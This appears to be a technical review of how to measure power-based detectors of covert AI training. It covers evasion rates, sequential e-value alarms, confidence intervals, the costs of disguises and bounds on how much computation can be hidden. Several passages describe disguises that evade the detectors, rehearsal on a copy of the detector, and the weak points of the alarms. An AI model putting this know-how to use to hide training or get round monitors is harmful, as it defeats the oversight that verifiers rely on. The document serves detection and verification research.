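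The ranking of attacks can also depend on how many tries each one gets. Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak's success rate on one model was 32 percentage points higher than another's. When they limited both to at most five responses, which also meant reducing the first jailbreak's five separate searches to one, its success rate was 50 points lower than the other's.

Repetition also magnifies errors in judging success. Suppose a check wrongly passes 2% of failed tries, and the tester counts a job as a success if any of 30 tries passes. An attack that never works would then score about 45%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes such a case with language models. The attack with the highest reported success rate, which works by generating many samples, had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's false positives.

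In jailbreak research, a failed attempt usually has almost no consequences for the attacker, but a failed attempt to evade a side-channel detector sets off an alarm. An operator with a 5% chance of success per run would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, but would also set off 19 alarms on average. If inspectors arrive after the first alarm, the operator has to succeed on the first try, and the chance of that is 5%.

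The operator could avoid this by rehearsing in private on a copy of the detector, where alarms have no consequences. Rehearsal helps only if a disguise that worked once will work again. A disguise that escaped because of a lucky pattern of meter noise probably won't, but the operator can have some confidence in one that escaped because it suits that particular job. A tester should therefore rerun each successful disguise and report how often it works again.

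Some hidden tasks need many undetected runs. If a project takes 20 runs, each with an independent 95% chance of evading detection, the chance that all 20 evade it is only 36%. A high evasion rate per run can therefore still leave the verifier with a good chance of discovering the project.

Testers also have to decide how to average success rates when some jobs had more tries than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 45 of 90 tries at one job and in none of 10 tries at another. Pooling the tries gives a success rate of 45%, while averaging the two jobs' rates gives 25%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines both versions and treats an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with a fixed budget, not as several independent attacks. The same rule makes sense for side channels. An engineer who revises a disguise ten times after seeing the detector's response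 has made one attempt with ten revisions, so the formula for independent tries does not apply.

### Average, worst and pooled rates

Rahman and Tajdari left each family of disguise out of training in turn, and their results show how much a summary across several disguises depends on which ones are included.

| Families included | Number | Mean evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, no access to the classifier | 14 | 6.2% |
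| The same, plus training spread over several GPUs | 18 | 4.8% |
| The same, plus those designed with access to the classifier | 20 | 7.8% |
| The most evasive family alone | 1 | 57.4% |

The mean evasion rate falls by more than a fifth from the first row to the second, although no disguise became easier to detect. It falls because the four added families almost never escaped. Anyone could lower a detector's mean further by adding more disguises that don't work. The mean also hides how uneven the results are. Eleven of the 20 families escaped less than 1% of the time, and five escaped more than 10%.

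The mean success rate also depends on how attacks are weighted. Rahman and Tajdari weight each family equally, but one of the first 14 families has 11 variants and eight have only one. Weighting every variant equally would lower the mean for those 14 families from 6.2% to 4.4%, mainly because the family with 11 variants was easy to catch.

A mean over families is the evasion rate for an operator who picks a family at random from the tester's list. A sensible operator who learned that one family works more than half the time would stop choosing at random. The mean is more useful for attackers who know nothing about the detector, but it should still weight each disguise by how often they would use it, and the number of variants a tester wrote is a poor guide to that.

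A pooled rate puts all the windows or runs into one calculation, so the disguises with the most recordings dominate it. If it also includes permitted work, as accuracy does, it is even less like an evasion rate. Rahman and Tajdari's headline accuracy of 98.2% is a pooled figure covering 26,496 windows of all kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp quote it as the mean over the 20 held-out families, but that mean is 92.2%. The mistake makes the average evasion rate look like 1.8% instead of 7.8%.

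The worst strategy is usually the most relevant figure for an informed operator, but it can still be too low. Suppose one disguise escapes on 30 jobs out of 100, and another escapes on a different 30. The worst strategy has an evasion rate of 30%, yet an operator who knows which disguise suits which job can hide 60 of them. In symbols, let *e*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if disguise *a* hides job *x* and 0 otherwise. Then

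mean over *x* of [ max over *a* of *e*(*a*, *x*) ] ≥ max over *a* of [ mean over *x* of *e*(*a*, *x*) ].

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side, which takes the best attack for each example, although they say the two sides are often close in practice. For a side-channel detector, the choice depends on what the operator can find out in advance. An operator who can test each job on a copy of the detector can get close to the left-hand side, while one who must use a single disguise for every job can achieve only the right-hand side.

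Reporting only the most successful disguise also overstates its evasion rate when each disguise has only a few runs. Suppose a tester tries 20 disguises on 30 runs each, and each disguise has a true evasion rate of 10%. There is about a 78% chance that at least one will evade detection in six or more of its runs, for an apparent rate of 20% or higher. The tester can correct this by choosing the most successful disguise on one set of runs and measuring its rate on new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish a jailbreak attack's success on the requests used to develop it from its success on new requests.

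Fresh runs remove the effect of luck on the worst rate, but a longer search can still find a worse one. The worst rate among Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises would therefore not be directly comparable with the worst among Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families, even if the two studies had used the same detector.

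## From single windows to whole runs, and how certain the rates are

The data-centre detector built by Kimpson and colleagues scores five-minute windows, but a large training run lasts for weeks. A verifier wants to know whether the detector would catch the run at some point, and the window rate alone doesn't answer that. A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If each window of permitted work has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag in a day is

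1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%.

A verifier who investigated every flag would therefore investigate an innocent data centre on most days. But the flags are still informative, because the detector flagged 27% of windows even under the most effective disguise in the study, compared with the 1% expected from permitted work. A rule for whole runs has to combine the evidence from many windows.

### Requiring several flagged windows

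*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of monitoring, points out that one unusual reading may be only a brief local anomaly. A persistence rule, such as Kimpson's three-of-five rule, deals with this by requiring several flags close together.

If windows are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance of three or more flags in a given set of five is about 0.001%. Requiring three flags in five therefore cuts the chance of any false alarm over a day of five-minute windows from 94% to less than 0.3%. The rule still catches obvious forbidden work, since a detector that flags 95% of forbidden windows will meet it in 99.9% of sets of five. If the detector flags only 27% of forbidden windows, about 13% of sets will meet the rule.

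These figures are too optimistic when neighbouring windows resemble each other. In Kimpson's continuous monitoring, each five-second window shares four seconds with the next, so a single brief disturbance can fall inside all five windows and set off an alarm. The tester therefore can't calculate the whole rule's false-alarm rate from the window rate, and has to measure it on permitted work.

Kimpson tried persistence rules from two-of-three to five-of-five. The detector caught all 188 hidden episodes under every rule, with at most two false alarms on decode and four on idle. The choice of rule probably mattered little because this kind of disguise left training scores above the threshold nearly all the time. It would matter more for a disguise that let scores exceed the threshold only occasionally.

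A persistence rule also ignores everything before the last few windows. A counting rule can cover a longer period, for example by raising an alarm if the detector flags at least three of the 12 windows in an hour. If the work is permitted and the windows are independent, the chance of such an alarm is about 0.02%. But the verifier must decide in advance when to count.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a scientist who tests the data after every few subjects and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but with most ordinary tests, a scientist who keeps testing will eventually find a significant result even if there is no real effect. A verifier who checks a meter every five minutes for years has the same problem.

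### A test that can run indefinitely

Kimpson and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define an e-value as a value of a non-negative random quantity whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the data centre is running only permitted work. The test has four steps:

1. Compare the score of the new window with the scores of 5,000 independent windows of permitted work. If *k* of them score at least as high, *p* = (1 + *k*) / 5,001.
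2. Convert this into an e-value, *e* = 1 / (2√*p*).
3. Multiply the e-values of all the windows so far.
4. Raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1/*α*. Kimpson and colleagues chose *α* = 0.1%, so the product has to exceed 1,000.

The formula in step 2 belongs to a family given by Vovk and Wang. It qualifies because *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for permitted work, and the average of 1 / (2√*p*) over that range is exactly 1.

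An e-value is like the payout on a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar, stakes everything on each window, and can't go into debt. As long as the work is permitted, each bet is fair or worse for the gambler. Under Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the gambler ever has 1,000 dollars is then at most one in 1,000, however long the betting lasts. The verifier can therefore check the e-value after every window and stop at any time.

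Here is an invented example.

| Window | Permitted windows scoring at least as high | *p* | *e* | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.010 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.79 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 15.8 | 63 |
| 4 | 1,249 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 63 |
| 5 | 199 | 0.040 | 2.5 | 156 |
| 6 | 19 | 0.004 | 7.9 | 1,236 |

The alarm comes after the sixth window, or half an hour. A detector with a 1% threshold would flag windows 1, 3 and 6. It would not flag window 5, so a rule that counts flagged windows would ignore that window, but it still raises the product of e-values. No single window can trigger the alarm, because the smallest possible *p* is 1/5,001, which gives an e-value of about 35.

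Watching continuously can be faster than waiting for a fixed amount of data. Ramdas and Wang give the example of deciding whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. The best fixed test needs 280 tosses. A sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, needs about 139 on average.

### What the guarantee assumes

Multiplying e-values is valid if the windows of permitted work are independent, or more generally if each e-value still averages at most 1 given everything seen before it. Suppose an innocent facility's background load gives *p* = 0.01 in one window and then stays the same for the next four. The product of the five e-values reaches 3,125 and sets off a false alarm, although only one unlikely event has occurred.

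Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is valid under any kind of dependence, but averaging would be useless here. No window can have an e-value above about 35, so the average could never reach 1,000.

Comparing every window with the same reference recordings creates another dependence between the *p* values, because an unrepresentative reference distorts them all together. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) calculated the effect on Fisher's test, an older method that also multiplies *p* values. With three times as many test recordings as reference recordings, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. A day of monitoring has only 288 windows against 5,000 in the reference, so by their formula a nominal rate of 0.1% becomes about 0.13%. The distortion grows if the verifier keeps the same reference for months.

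The test also takes longer to detect training that starts after a long period of permitted work. Permitted work usually shrinks the product by a factor of about 0.82 per window, so after a day of it the product is typically around 10⁻²⁴. If training then starts and every window has *p* = 0.01, each window multiplies the product by five. A fresh test would raise the alarm after five windows, or 25 minutes, but the test that had been running for a day would need 39 windows, or more than three hours.

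One remedy is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as the CUSUM procedure does. This gives up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, instead control the average run length, the average time until the first false alarm. If that average is 1,000 days and the risk is the same every day, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 31%. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends controlling the average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable, and the chance of ever having one when false alarms are very damaging. An accusation of breaking an international agreement seems closer to the second case, although a verifier who only asks for more information after an alarm could tolerate occasional false alarms.

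A verifier can also keep the stronger guarantee and still react quickly. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial stake among many tests that start at different times. A verifier could, for example, split one dollar evenly among 48 tests, one starting each hour over two days. The test that starts when the training does must then multiply its stake by 48,000 instead of 1,000, which takes seven windows at *p* = 0.01, or 35 minutes. Liu and colleagues use a more elaborate division that needs no end date. Their detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the innocent period's length, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid that growth. In their experiments, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier methods after 4,000 to 8,000 innocent samples, which would be two to four weeks of five-minute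 windows.

### A simulated day in a data centre

In the October 2026 study, Kimpson and colleagues applied the e-value test to simulated power traces lasting 24 hours. They adapted a published model of the power used by AI training and wrote their own for inference. In each trace, one main job uses 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of existing models) share the rest. The main job is training in a forbidden run and inference in a permitted one, and the small jobs are of the same kinds in both. The detector therefore has to find one large training run among several small ones that are always allowed.

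The researchers simulated 200 forbidden runs for each of the two most effective disguises, and 2,000 permitted runs. Training begins at the start of each forbidden trace, so the results don't include the delay that an innocent period beforehand would cause.

| Time watched | Runs flagged, most effective disguise |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

For the other disguise, which hid 55% of windows, the test flagged 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all within six. It raised three false alarms in the 2,000 permitted runs, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the target of 0.1%. A counting rule raised two false alarms but flagged fewer of the forbidden runs.

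These results are much better than the window rates, but they come from a model. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and did not check their inference model against measured traces. They also warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in the simulation, for example because the same background jobs run for weeks.

### Why the first hour caught only 44%

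If the detector flags 27% of windows and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one flag in an hour is 1 − 0.73¹², or about 98%. In the test, the detector caught only 44% of runs within an hour. The rate was lower partly because the alarm rule was stricter and partly because windows in the same run resemble each other.

We can roughly estimate the size of each effect with an intermediate calculation. The counting rule with three flags in 12 windows is about as strict as the e-value test, but its performance on independent windows is easy to calculate.

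| Windows | Alarm rule | False alarms in an hour | Forbidden runs flagged in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 27% flagged | One flag | 11% | 98% |
| Independent, 27% flagged | Three flags | 0.02% | 67% |
| Simulated runs | E-value product above 1,000 | At most 0.1% in theory | 44% |

The stricter rule accounts for a drop of about 31 percentage points, and the resemblance between windows accounts for roughly another 23. The split is approximate because the last two rows use different rules. Kimpson and colleagues found that their counting rule flagged fewer runs than the e-value test, so using the same rule in both rows would probably make the drop due to resemblance larger.

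Windows from the same run resemble each other because each simulated run keeps its training rhythm and background jobs all day. Some runs are easy to detect in nearly every window and others hard in nearly every window. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every window of 27% of runs and no windows of the rest, and watching for a day would catch no more runs than watching for five minutes.

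In 15 of the 200 simulated runs with the most effective disguise, the detector flagged 2% of windows or fewer, close to the 1% it flags for permitted work. About 26 runs went undetected for the whole day. For 25 of them, the e-values did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them however long it ran. The 87% caught within the day is therefore close to the most this test can catch.

A different e-value might catch some of them. The product grows in the long run only if the geometric mean of the *p* values is below 0.25. For permitted work it is about 0.37, so a run at 0.30 is detectably unusual, but the test loses money on it by betting too aggressively. Vovk and Wang's family of formulas is

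*e* = *κ* *p*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1,

and Kimpson and colleagues used *κ* = 1/2. With *κ* = 0.83, a run with a geometric mean of 0.30 would typically reach 1,000 after about 31 hours. The verifier doesn't know the best *κ* in advance, but Vovk and Wang also give a formula that averages over all of them. A run whose scores had exactly the same distribution as permitted work would escape any version of the test.

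### Putting an interval around a rate

A rate estimated from a limited number of trials needs an interval showing which true rates are compatible with it. The simplest textbook formula adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but it works badly near 0% and 100%, where the rates of good detectors usually fall. For three false alarms in 2,000 runs, it gives an interval from −0.02% to 0.32%.

The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. For an observed rate *r* in *n* independent trials, its limits are

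[ *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the three false alarms, it runs from 0.05% to 0.44%, so the true rate could be half the 0.1% target or more than four times as high. For the 87% of runs flagged within a day, it runs from 82% to 91%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the lowest true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still be plausible. The interval always contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, whereas the Wilson interval is usually narrower but can contain the true rate slightly less often than stated. Either is suitable for most detector studies, as long as the trials are independent and the authors say which one they used.

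Neither interval includes uncertainty about the threshold. For the window rates in the data-centre study, Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that at most two of 200 permitted traces exceeded it. By chance alone, the true false-alarm rate of such a threshold could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. They state that their Wilson intervals for the detection rates leave out this uncertainty. The 73% evasion rate has a Wilson interval of about 66 to 79%, which would be wider if it allowed for error in the threshold.

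### What counts as one trial

Kimpson's November 2026 detector caught 188 hidden episodes out of 188. That doesn't prove a detection rate of 100%, since a detector that misses one episode in 200 would have a good chance of the same result. If the true rate is *d* and the episodes are independent, the chance of catching all 188 is *d*¹⁸⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*d* = 0.05^(1/188) ≈ 98.4%,

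which is the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound.

The episodes were probably not independent, however. They came from seven runs on one GPU on one day, and all of them used the same general kind of disguise. Something about a run may make all its episodes easy to catch, so the lower bound changes greatly with the choice of unit:

| Unit treated as independent | Caught | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
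| Episode | 188 of 188 | 98.4% |
| Run | 7 of 7 | 65% |
| GPU | 1 of 1 | 5% |

The 65% is too pessimistic if conditions varied within the runs, and Kimpson does not claim that the result applies to other GPUs. The right unit to count depends on the claim. Episodes may be suitable for a claim about further episodes in the same runs, but a claim about new runs requires many runs, and a claim about other chips requires many chips. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 90% of runs, a tester needs 29 independent runs without a miss. To show 99%, the tester needs 299.

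The same problem affects studies with far more recordings. The 200 disguised runs in the data-centre simulation contain 57,600 windows. If *m* is the number of windows per run and *ρ* the correlation between windows in the same run, the effective number of independent windows is roughly

total windows / (1 + (*m* − 1) *ρ*).

Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between windows within each run, the 57,600 windows are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to only 200, one for each run. Thummala and colleagues tested their firmware detector on only one microcontroller, so more recordings from it would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the detector performs on a second chip.

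A tester can sample chips or runs at random, but an attacker chooses a disguise because it works. A tester's list of twenty disguises is therefore not a random sample of what attackers will use, and an interval calculated across the list doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new one. The tester can still give a separate interval for each disguise, based on independent runs.

### Resampling in blocks

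When a study has only a few long runs, a bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in its rates. An ordinary bootstrap draws single windows at random, some several times and others not at all, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. This interval is too narrow because the method treats the windows as independent.

A block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive windows, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring windows. For a rate from one run, Kimpson draws one-minute blocks of 12 five-second windows and repeats this 2,000 times. With two runs, the procedure resamples within each run and pools the results. With three or more, it resamples whole runs. The blocks must last longer than the correlation between windows. Even then, resampling one day's recordings can't show how much the rate varies from day to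 day.

A bootstrap also fails when the detector caught every episode, because every resample then contains only caught episodes and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For groups of episodes, Kimpson therefore reports the smaller of two lower bounds, one from Clopper–Pearson and one from a bootstrap over blocks of four episodes.

False alarms have the same problem. Kimpson's detector raised no alarms in 0.475 hours of declared decode on the test day, and the block bootstrap puts the share of time in alarm between 0.0% and 0.0%. That looks very certain for less than half an hour of data. A separate calculation for the number of alarms gives a more realistic answer. If alarms occur independently at an average of *λ* per hour, the chance of none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475*λ*). This equals 5% when

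*λ* = −ln(0.05) / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour.

So the recording can't rule out a detector that raises a false alarm every ten minutes. Kimpson reports this bound and notes that it is approximate because overlapping windows make alarms correlated.

The idle recordings are more informative because they are longer. One alarm in 8.35 hours gives an upper bound of about 0.6 false alarms an hour, which is still about 14 a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate on decode is below one a day, a tester would need about 72 hours of decode without an alarm, preferably from many separate runs.

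## What evasion costs and how much it hides

An evasion rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker gave up and how much forbidden work went undetected. Suppose two evasion methods each avoid detection half the time, but training runs at 90% of its normal speed under one and at 10% under the other. An operator would need nine times as many chips to do the same work with the slower method.

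### Lost speed and lost learning

A disguise can reduce throughput, the number of training tokens processed per second, or it can reduce how much the model learns from each token. Gargiulo and Kulp measured throughput. They define the penalty as

*d* = 1 − (tokens per second in disguise) / (tokens per second in full fine-tuning),

where full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. They give penalties for four of their 17 models, and the last column of the table converts these into extra time per token.

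| Disguise | Throughput lost | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Altered parameter updates | 28.1–55.8% | 39–126% |
| Slowed training | 39.1–41.7% | 64–72% |
| Training mixed with inference | 48.1–56.2% | 93–128% |
| Low-rank training mixed with inference | 33.8–69.3% | 51–226% |

The low-rank disguise was the hardest to detect, and it also slowed training the most on three of the four models. The operator probably loses more than the table suggests. Honest low-rank training is generally much faster than full fine-tuning, so using it as the baseline would show a larger slowdown. Low-rank training also limits which parameters the operator can change, a loss that tokens per second doesn't measure.

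The data-centre study by Kimpson and colleagues defines cost differently, as the increase in time per token:

*c* = *d* / (1 − *d*).

A run that loses 69.3% of its throughput keeps 30.7%, so each token takes 1/0.307 = 3.26 times as long, an increase of 226%. A loss of 28.1% is an increase of 39%. The two measures are close for small losses but far apart for large ones. For example, a 90% loss of throughput is a 900% increase in time per token. The data-centre paper quotes Gargiulo and Kulp's throughput losses of 28 to 69% just after its own increases in time of 159% and more, without converting them. A reader could easily conclude that their disguises slowed the runs much less than they did.

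The throughput loss shows how much work gets done in a fixed time. With a 69.3% loss, 30 days of chip time yield about nine days' worth of training. The increase in time per token shows how many extra chips or days a particular model would need. Extra days also give the verifier more recordings in which to find the training.

A disguise's effect on learning is harder to measure, because someone has to train a model. In the data-centre study, the disguise that hid 55% of windows had no measurable effect on throughput, and Kimpson and colleagues expected none from the related form that hid 73%. They then trained a small language model on 400 million tokens three times under each disguise, and worked out how many tokens honest training needed to reach the same loss. Honest training needed about 109 million tokens to match the first disguise, so that disguise required 267% more computation (plus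 or minus 33 percentage points). It needed about 207 million to match the second, which therefore required 93% more (plus or minus 6 points). When they tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised runs, the extra computation for the second disguise fell only to 81%. They did not repeat this tuning for the first disguise.

If a disguise both slows the processing of each token and increases the number of tokens needed, the two effects multiply. A run that takes 50% longer per token and needs 50% more tokens takes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as long. Gargiulo and Kulp did not train to a target loss, so their penalties leave out any extra tokens needed because the model learns less from each one.

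Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the economics of evasion are "unviable at frontier scale", but they don't report how much any of their 20 families of disguise reduces throughput. Their conclusion may be true for a commercial developer, but perhaps not for a government that wanted one secret model.

They did measure another burden of evasion, its extra power use, perhaps without intending to. On one desktop computer, they compared the power that the GPU reported with the power at the wall socket. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts for four kinds of disguise that kept the computer's main processor busy. The GPU's telemetry could not show this extra work, but a cheap plug-in meter did. A verifier with a second sensor can therefore use the extra power as evidence of a disguise.

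### Plotting evasion against cost

An evasion plot shows the attacker's cost on the horizontal axis and the share of forbidden work that escapes detection on the vertical axis, with one point for each tested setting. The attacker can ignore any setting when another hides more for the same cost or less. The remaining points show the most that the tested disguises can hide at each cost.

The shape of the plot depends on which costs it includes. The table gives the four most evasive results from the data-centre study.

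| Disguise | Windows hidden | Extra time per token | Extra tokens for the same loss | Total extra chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective | 73% | None expected | 93% | 93% |
| Related form | 55% | About 0% | 267% | 267% |
| Another kind, moderate strength | 24% | 159% | None expected | 159% |
| The same kind, greater strength | 12% | 375% | None expected | 375% |

If the plot counts only throughput, the operator can hide 73% of windows with no overhead. If it counts total chip time, the same disguise has an overhead of 93%. The other three are still not worth using, since they have more overhead and hide less. None of the other settings hid more than 5% of windows, so the curve stays near the bottom until an overhead of 93% and then jumps to 73%. The jump may be less abrupt in reality, because Kimpson and colleagues report only one strength of the most effective form, and a milder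 version might hide a moderate share of windows with less overhead.

Readers can use the same kind of plot to compare detectors at equal overhead. The disguise with 159% overhead hid 88% of windows from the better of the two simple detectors in the study, but only 24% from the main detector. An improved detector may be worth having even if evasion remains possible, because the operator needs more overhead to hide the same amount.

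### Why the costs may change with scale

Training the 30-million-parameter model in the learning experiment took about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A United States executive order, in force from 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than a billion times as many. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings on how evasion affects learning hold at that scale.

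There is a specific reason to expect a change. The two most effective disguises interfere with the batch size, the number of examples behind each update of the parameters. A larger batch makes each update more accurate, but beyond a critical size the improvement is too small to justify the extra data. In a simple model from 2018, an update on a batch of *B* examples makes a fraction

*B* / (*B* + *B*ₙ)

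of the progress of an update on unlimited data. The noise scale *B*ₙ measures how much individual examples disagree about which way to move the parameters. If it is large compared with the batch, progress per example hardly depends on batch size, and the disguise costs little. At the noise scale measured in the small experiment, this model predicts a cost of 163% for the disguise that actually cost 267%. At a noise scale about nine times larger, it predicts 53%.

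Large runs probably have larger critical batch sizes. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints from different points in the training of two language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They trained from each checkpoint for two billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. *OpenGNS* (2026) likewise found that the noise scale depends mainly on the loss a model has reached and little on its size. So the small number of training tokens in the experiment may matter more than the model's small size.

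That suggests a lower overhead at large scale, but developers of large models may already use batches close to the critical size, which would push the overhead back up. The formula can't settle this. Merrill and colleagues found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale only as a guide to intuition. An underestimated critical size should make the predicted overhead too high, yet in the small experiment the prediction was too low. Until someone measures the overhead on a larger run, a verifier should not rely on the 93% figure for large runs.

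### How much computation a power reading can rule out

All these figures come from specific disguises that people tried. In their covert-compute paper, Kimpson and colleagues instead calculate the most computation that any operator could hide. They examine a method from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which a verifier would estimate total computation from physical measurements and re-run part of the declared work.

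The calculation uses only the total energy over a period. The operator declares a number of operations, and the verifier checks whether the energy is consistent with that number. Because the energy per operation varies, a range of operation counts would fit the same reading. *β* is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the reading, divided by the number of operations the machine could do in that period in the declared number format. A *β* of 0.5 means that the hidden work could be as much as half of what the machine can do in that period.

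Hidden work has to satisfy two limits. Its energy must fit within the verifier's uncertainty about the honest work, and the work itself must fit on the part of the machine that the declared work leaves free. The smaller limit applies:

*β*(*h*) = min[ *h* (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *r*₀ + *b*, (1 − *h*) *γ* ].

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. An honest operation may need between *r*₁ and *r*₂ units of energy, and a hidden one needs at least *r*₀. The term *b* is the uncertainty about idle power and other overhead, and *γ* is the speed of the fastest hidden format relative to the declared one.

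On an NVIDIA A100, the researchers measured *r*₁ = 1.10, *r*₂ = 2.19 and *r*₀ = 0.51 picojoules, which gives *b* ≈ 0.26. The chip's published speeds give *γ* = 2. The energy limit rises with *h* because more declared work means more uncertainty, and the capacity limit falls as *h* rises. The worst case for the verifier is *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16.

More knowledge, or more assumptions about the operator, lowers the figure. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it. The last column shows what *β* would mean if it stayed constant for a whole day.

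| Added condition | *β*, worst case | Hidden work per day, in hours at full declared speed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier has a perfect meter and can confirm the declared number format | 1.16 | 27.8 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work under observed operating conditions | 0.34 | 8.2 |
| Hidden operations need at least as much energy as those in two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 1.7 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 1.4 |

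The first reduction is not yet achievable. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran it. Otherwise, *β* stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. If the difference were larger, as it might be between manufacturers, the figure would be about 0.54.

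The largest proportional reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about the hidden work. If the operator has useful work that needs less energy per operation than the two measured examples, the lower figure doesn't apply. The 0.059 result is therefore a case study of what is achievable under favourable conditions, and the researchers present it as one.

### Bounds from below and from above

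A successful attack sets a lower bound on how much work can be hidden. Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of an A100's capacity while keeping total energy within the verifier's limit, though the repeat that used the most energy came within 1% of that limit. The calculation sets an upper bound of 1.16, so if the assumptions hold, the true worst case for a verifier who can confirm only the number format lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

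Part of the gap exists because the calculation assumes that every unknown takes the value most favourable to the operator, a combination that may be impossible in a real run. The attack also used a lower share of declared work than the worst case. At that share, the upper bound is 0.72, so the gap is considerably smaller.

An upper bound holds only if the measured ranges include everything the operator can do. The researchers could not control the A100's clock, which varied by only about 3% during the main measurements. An operator who could change it freely might widen the range of energies and raise the bound above 1.16, though the capacity limit would still keep it at or below 2.

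Research on differential privacy uses the same pair of bounds. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that proofs give an upper bound on the leak and attacks, called audits, give a lower bound. It calls the lower bound a "moving target" because better attacks can only raise it. For the standard private training algorithm, attacks often reach within about 30% of the proven limit.

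The two bounds can also check each other. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that a proof may be too pessimistic, or wrong because of a mistake in the analysis or the software. If an attack exceeds a proven limit, the proof or its implementation is wrong. Similarly, if someone hid 1.3 times an A100's capacity under the stated conditions, one of the measured ranges would have to be too narrow.

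Modi and colleagues report that existing attacks found almost no leak in their modified algorithm, although its proven upper bound was no lower than before. Either the algorithm leaks less, or the attacks miss some of the leak. Tests of the detectors of hidden training leave a similar uncertainty, but with no proven limit on evasion. Apart from sampling error, the measured evasion rates are lower bounds on what an operator could achieve, and the only certain upper bound is 100%.

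### How much computation, and what kind

Detectors can catch nearly all undisguised training even when a power meter cannot rule out a whole machine's worth of hidden work, because they identify the kind of computation that ran, while *β* concerns the amount. Similarly, a monthly electricity bill can't show how many loads of washing a household did, because some machines use less energy than others, but a minute-by-minute record could still show clearly that a washing machine had been running.

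The two methods also use different parts of the signal. The calculation of *β* adds up the energy, regardless of how the power varied over time. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses 30 features that describe the shape of the current but not its absolute size, so doubling every value in a recording would leave the detector's score unchanged.

The rule that the verifier has to enforce determines which result matters more. If an agreement bans all training on certain chips, the right kind of detector may be enough. If it allows training below a limit, as many proposals do, the verifier also has to know how large a run is. The data-centre detector would also find the rhythm of a permitted small run. Kimpson and colleagues say that judging a run's size would require knowing its total energy, which only weakly constrains how much computation was done.

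A verifier would do better with both methods than with either alone, but nobody has measured by how much. The hidden work in the 0.41 test was simple arithmetic rather than training, and the test checked only its total energy. Training hidden in the same way might still be detectable from the shape of its power draw.

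## Measurement noise and differences between devices

Every published detection rate comes from a particular sensor and machine over a few days. A verifier will use other sensors and machines on other days, so permitted work will score slightly differently. Because of this extra spread, the verifier has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, which helps an operator who disguises forbidden work.

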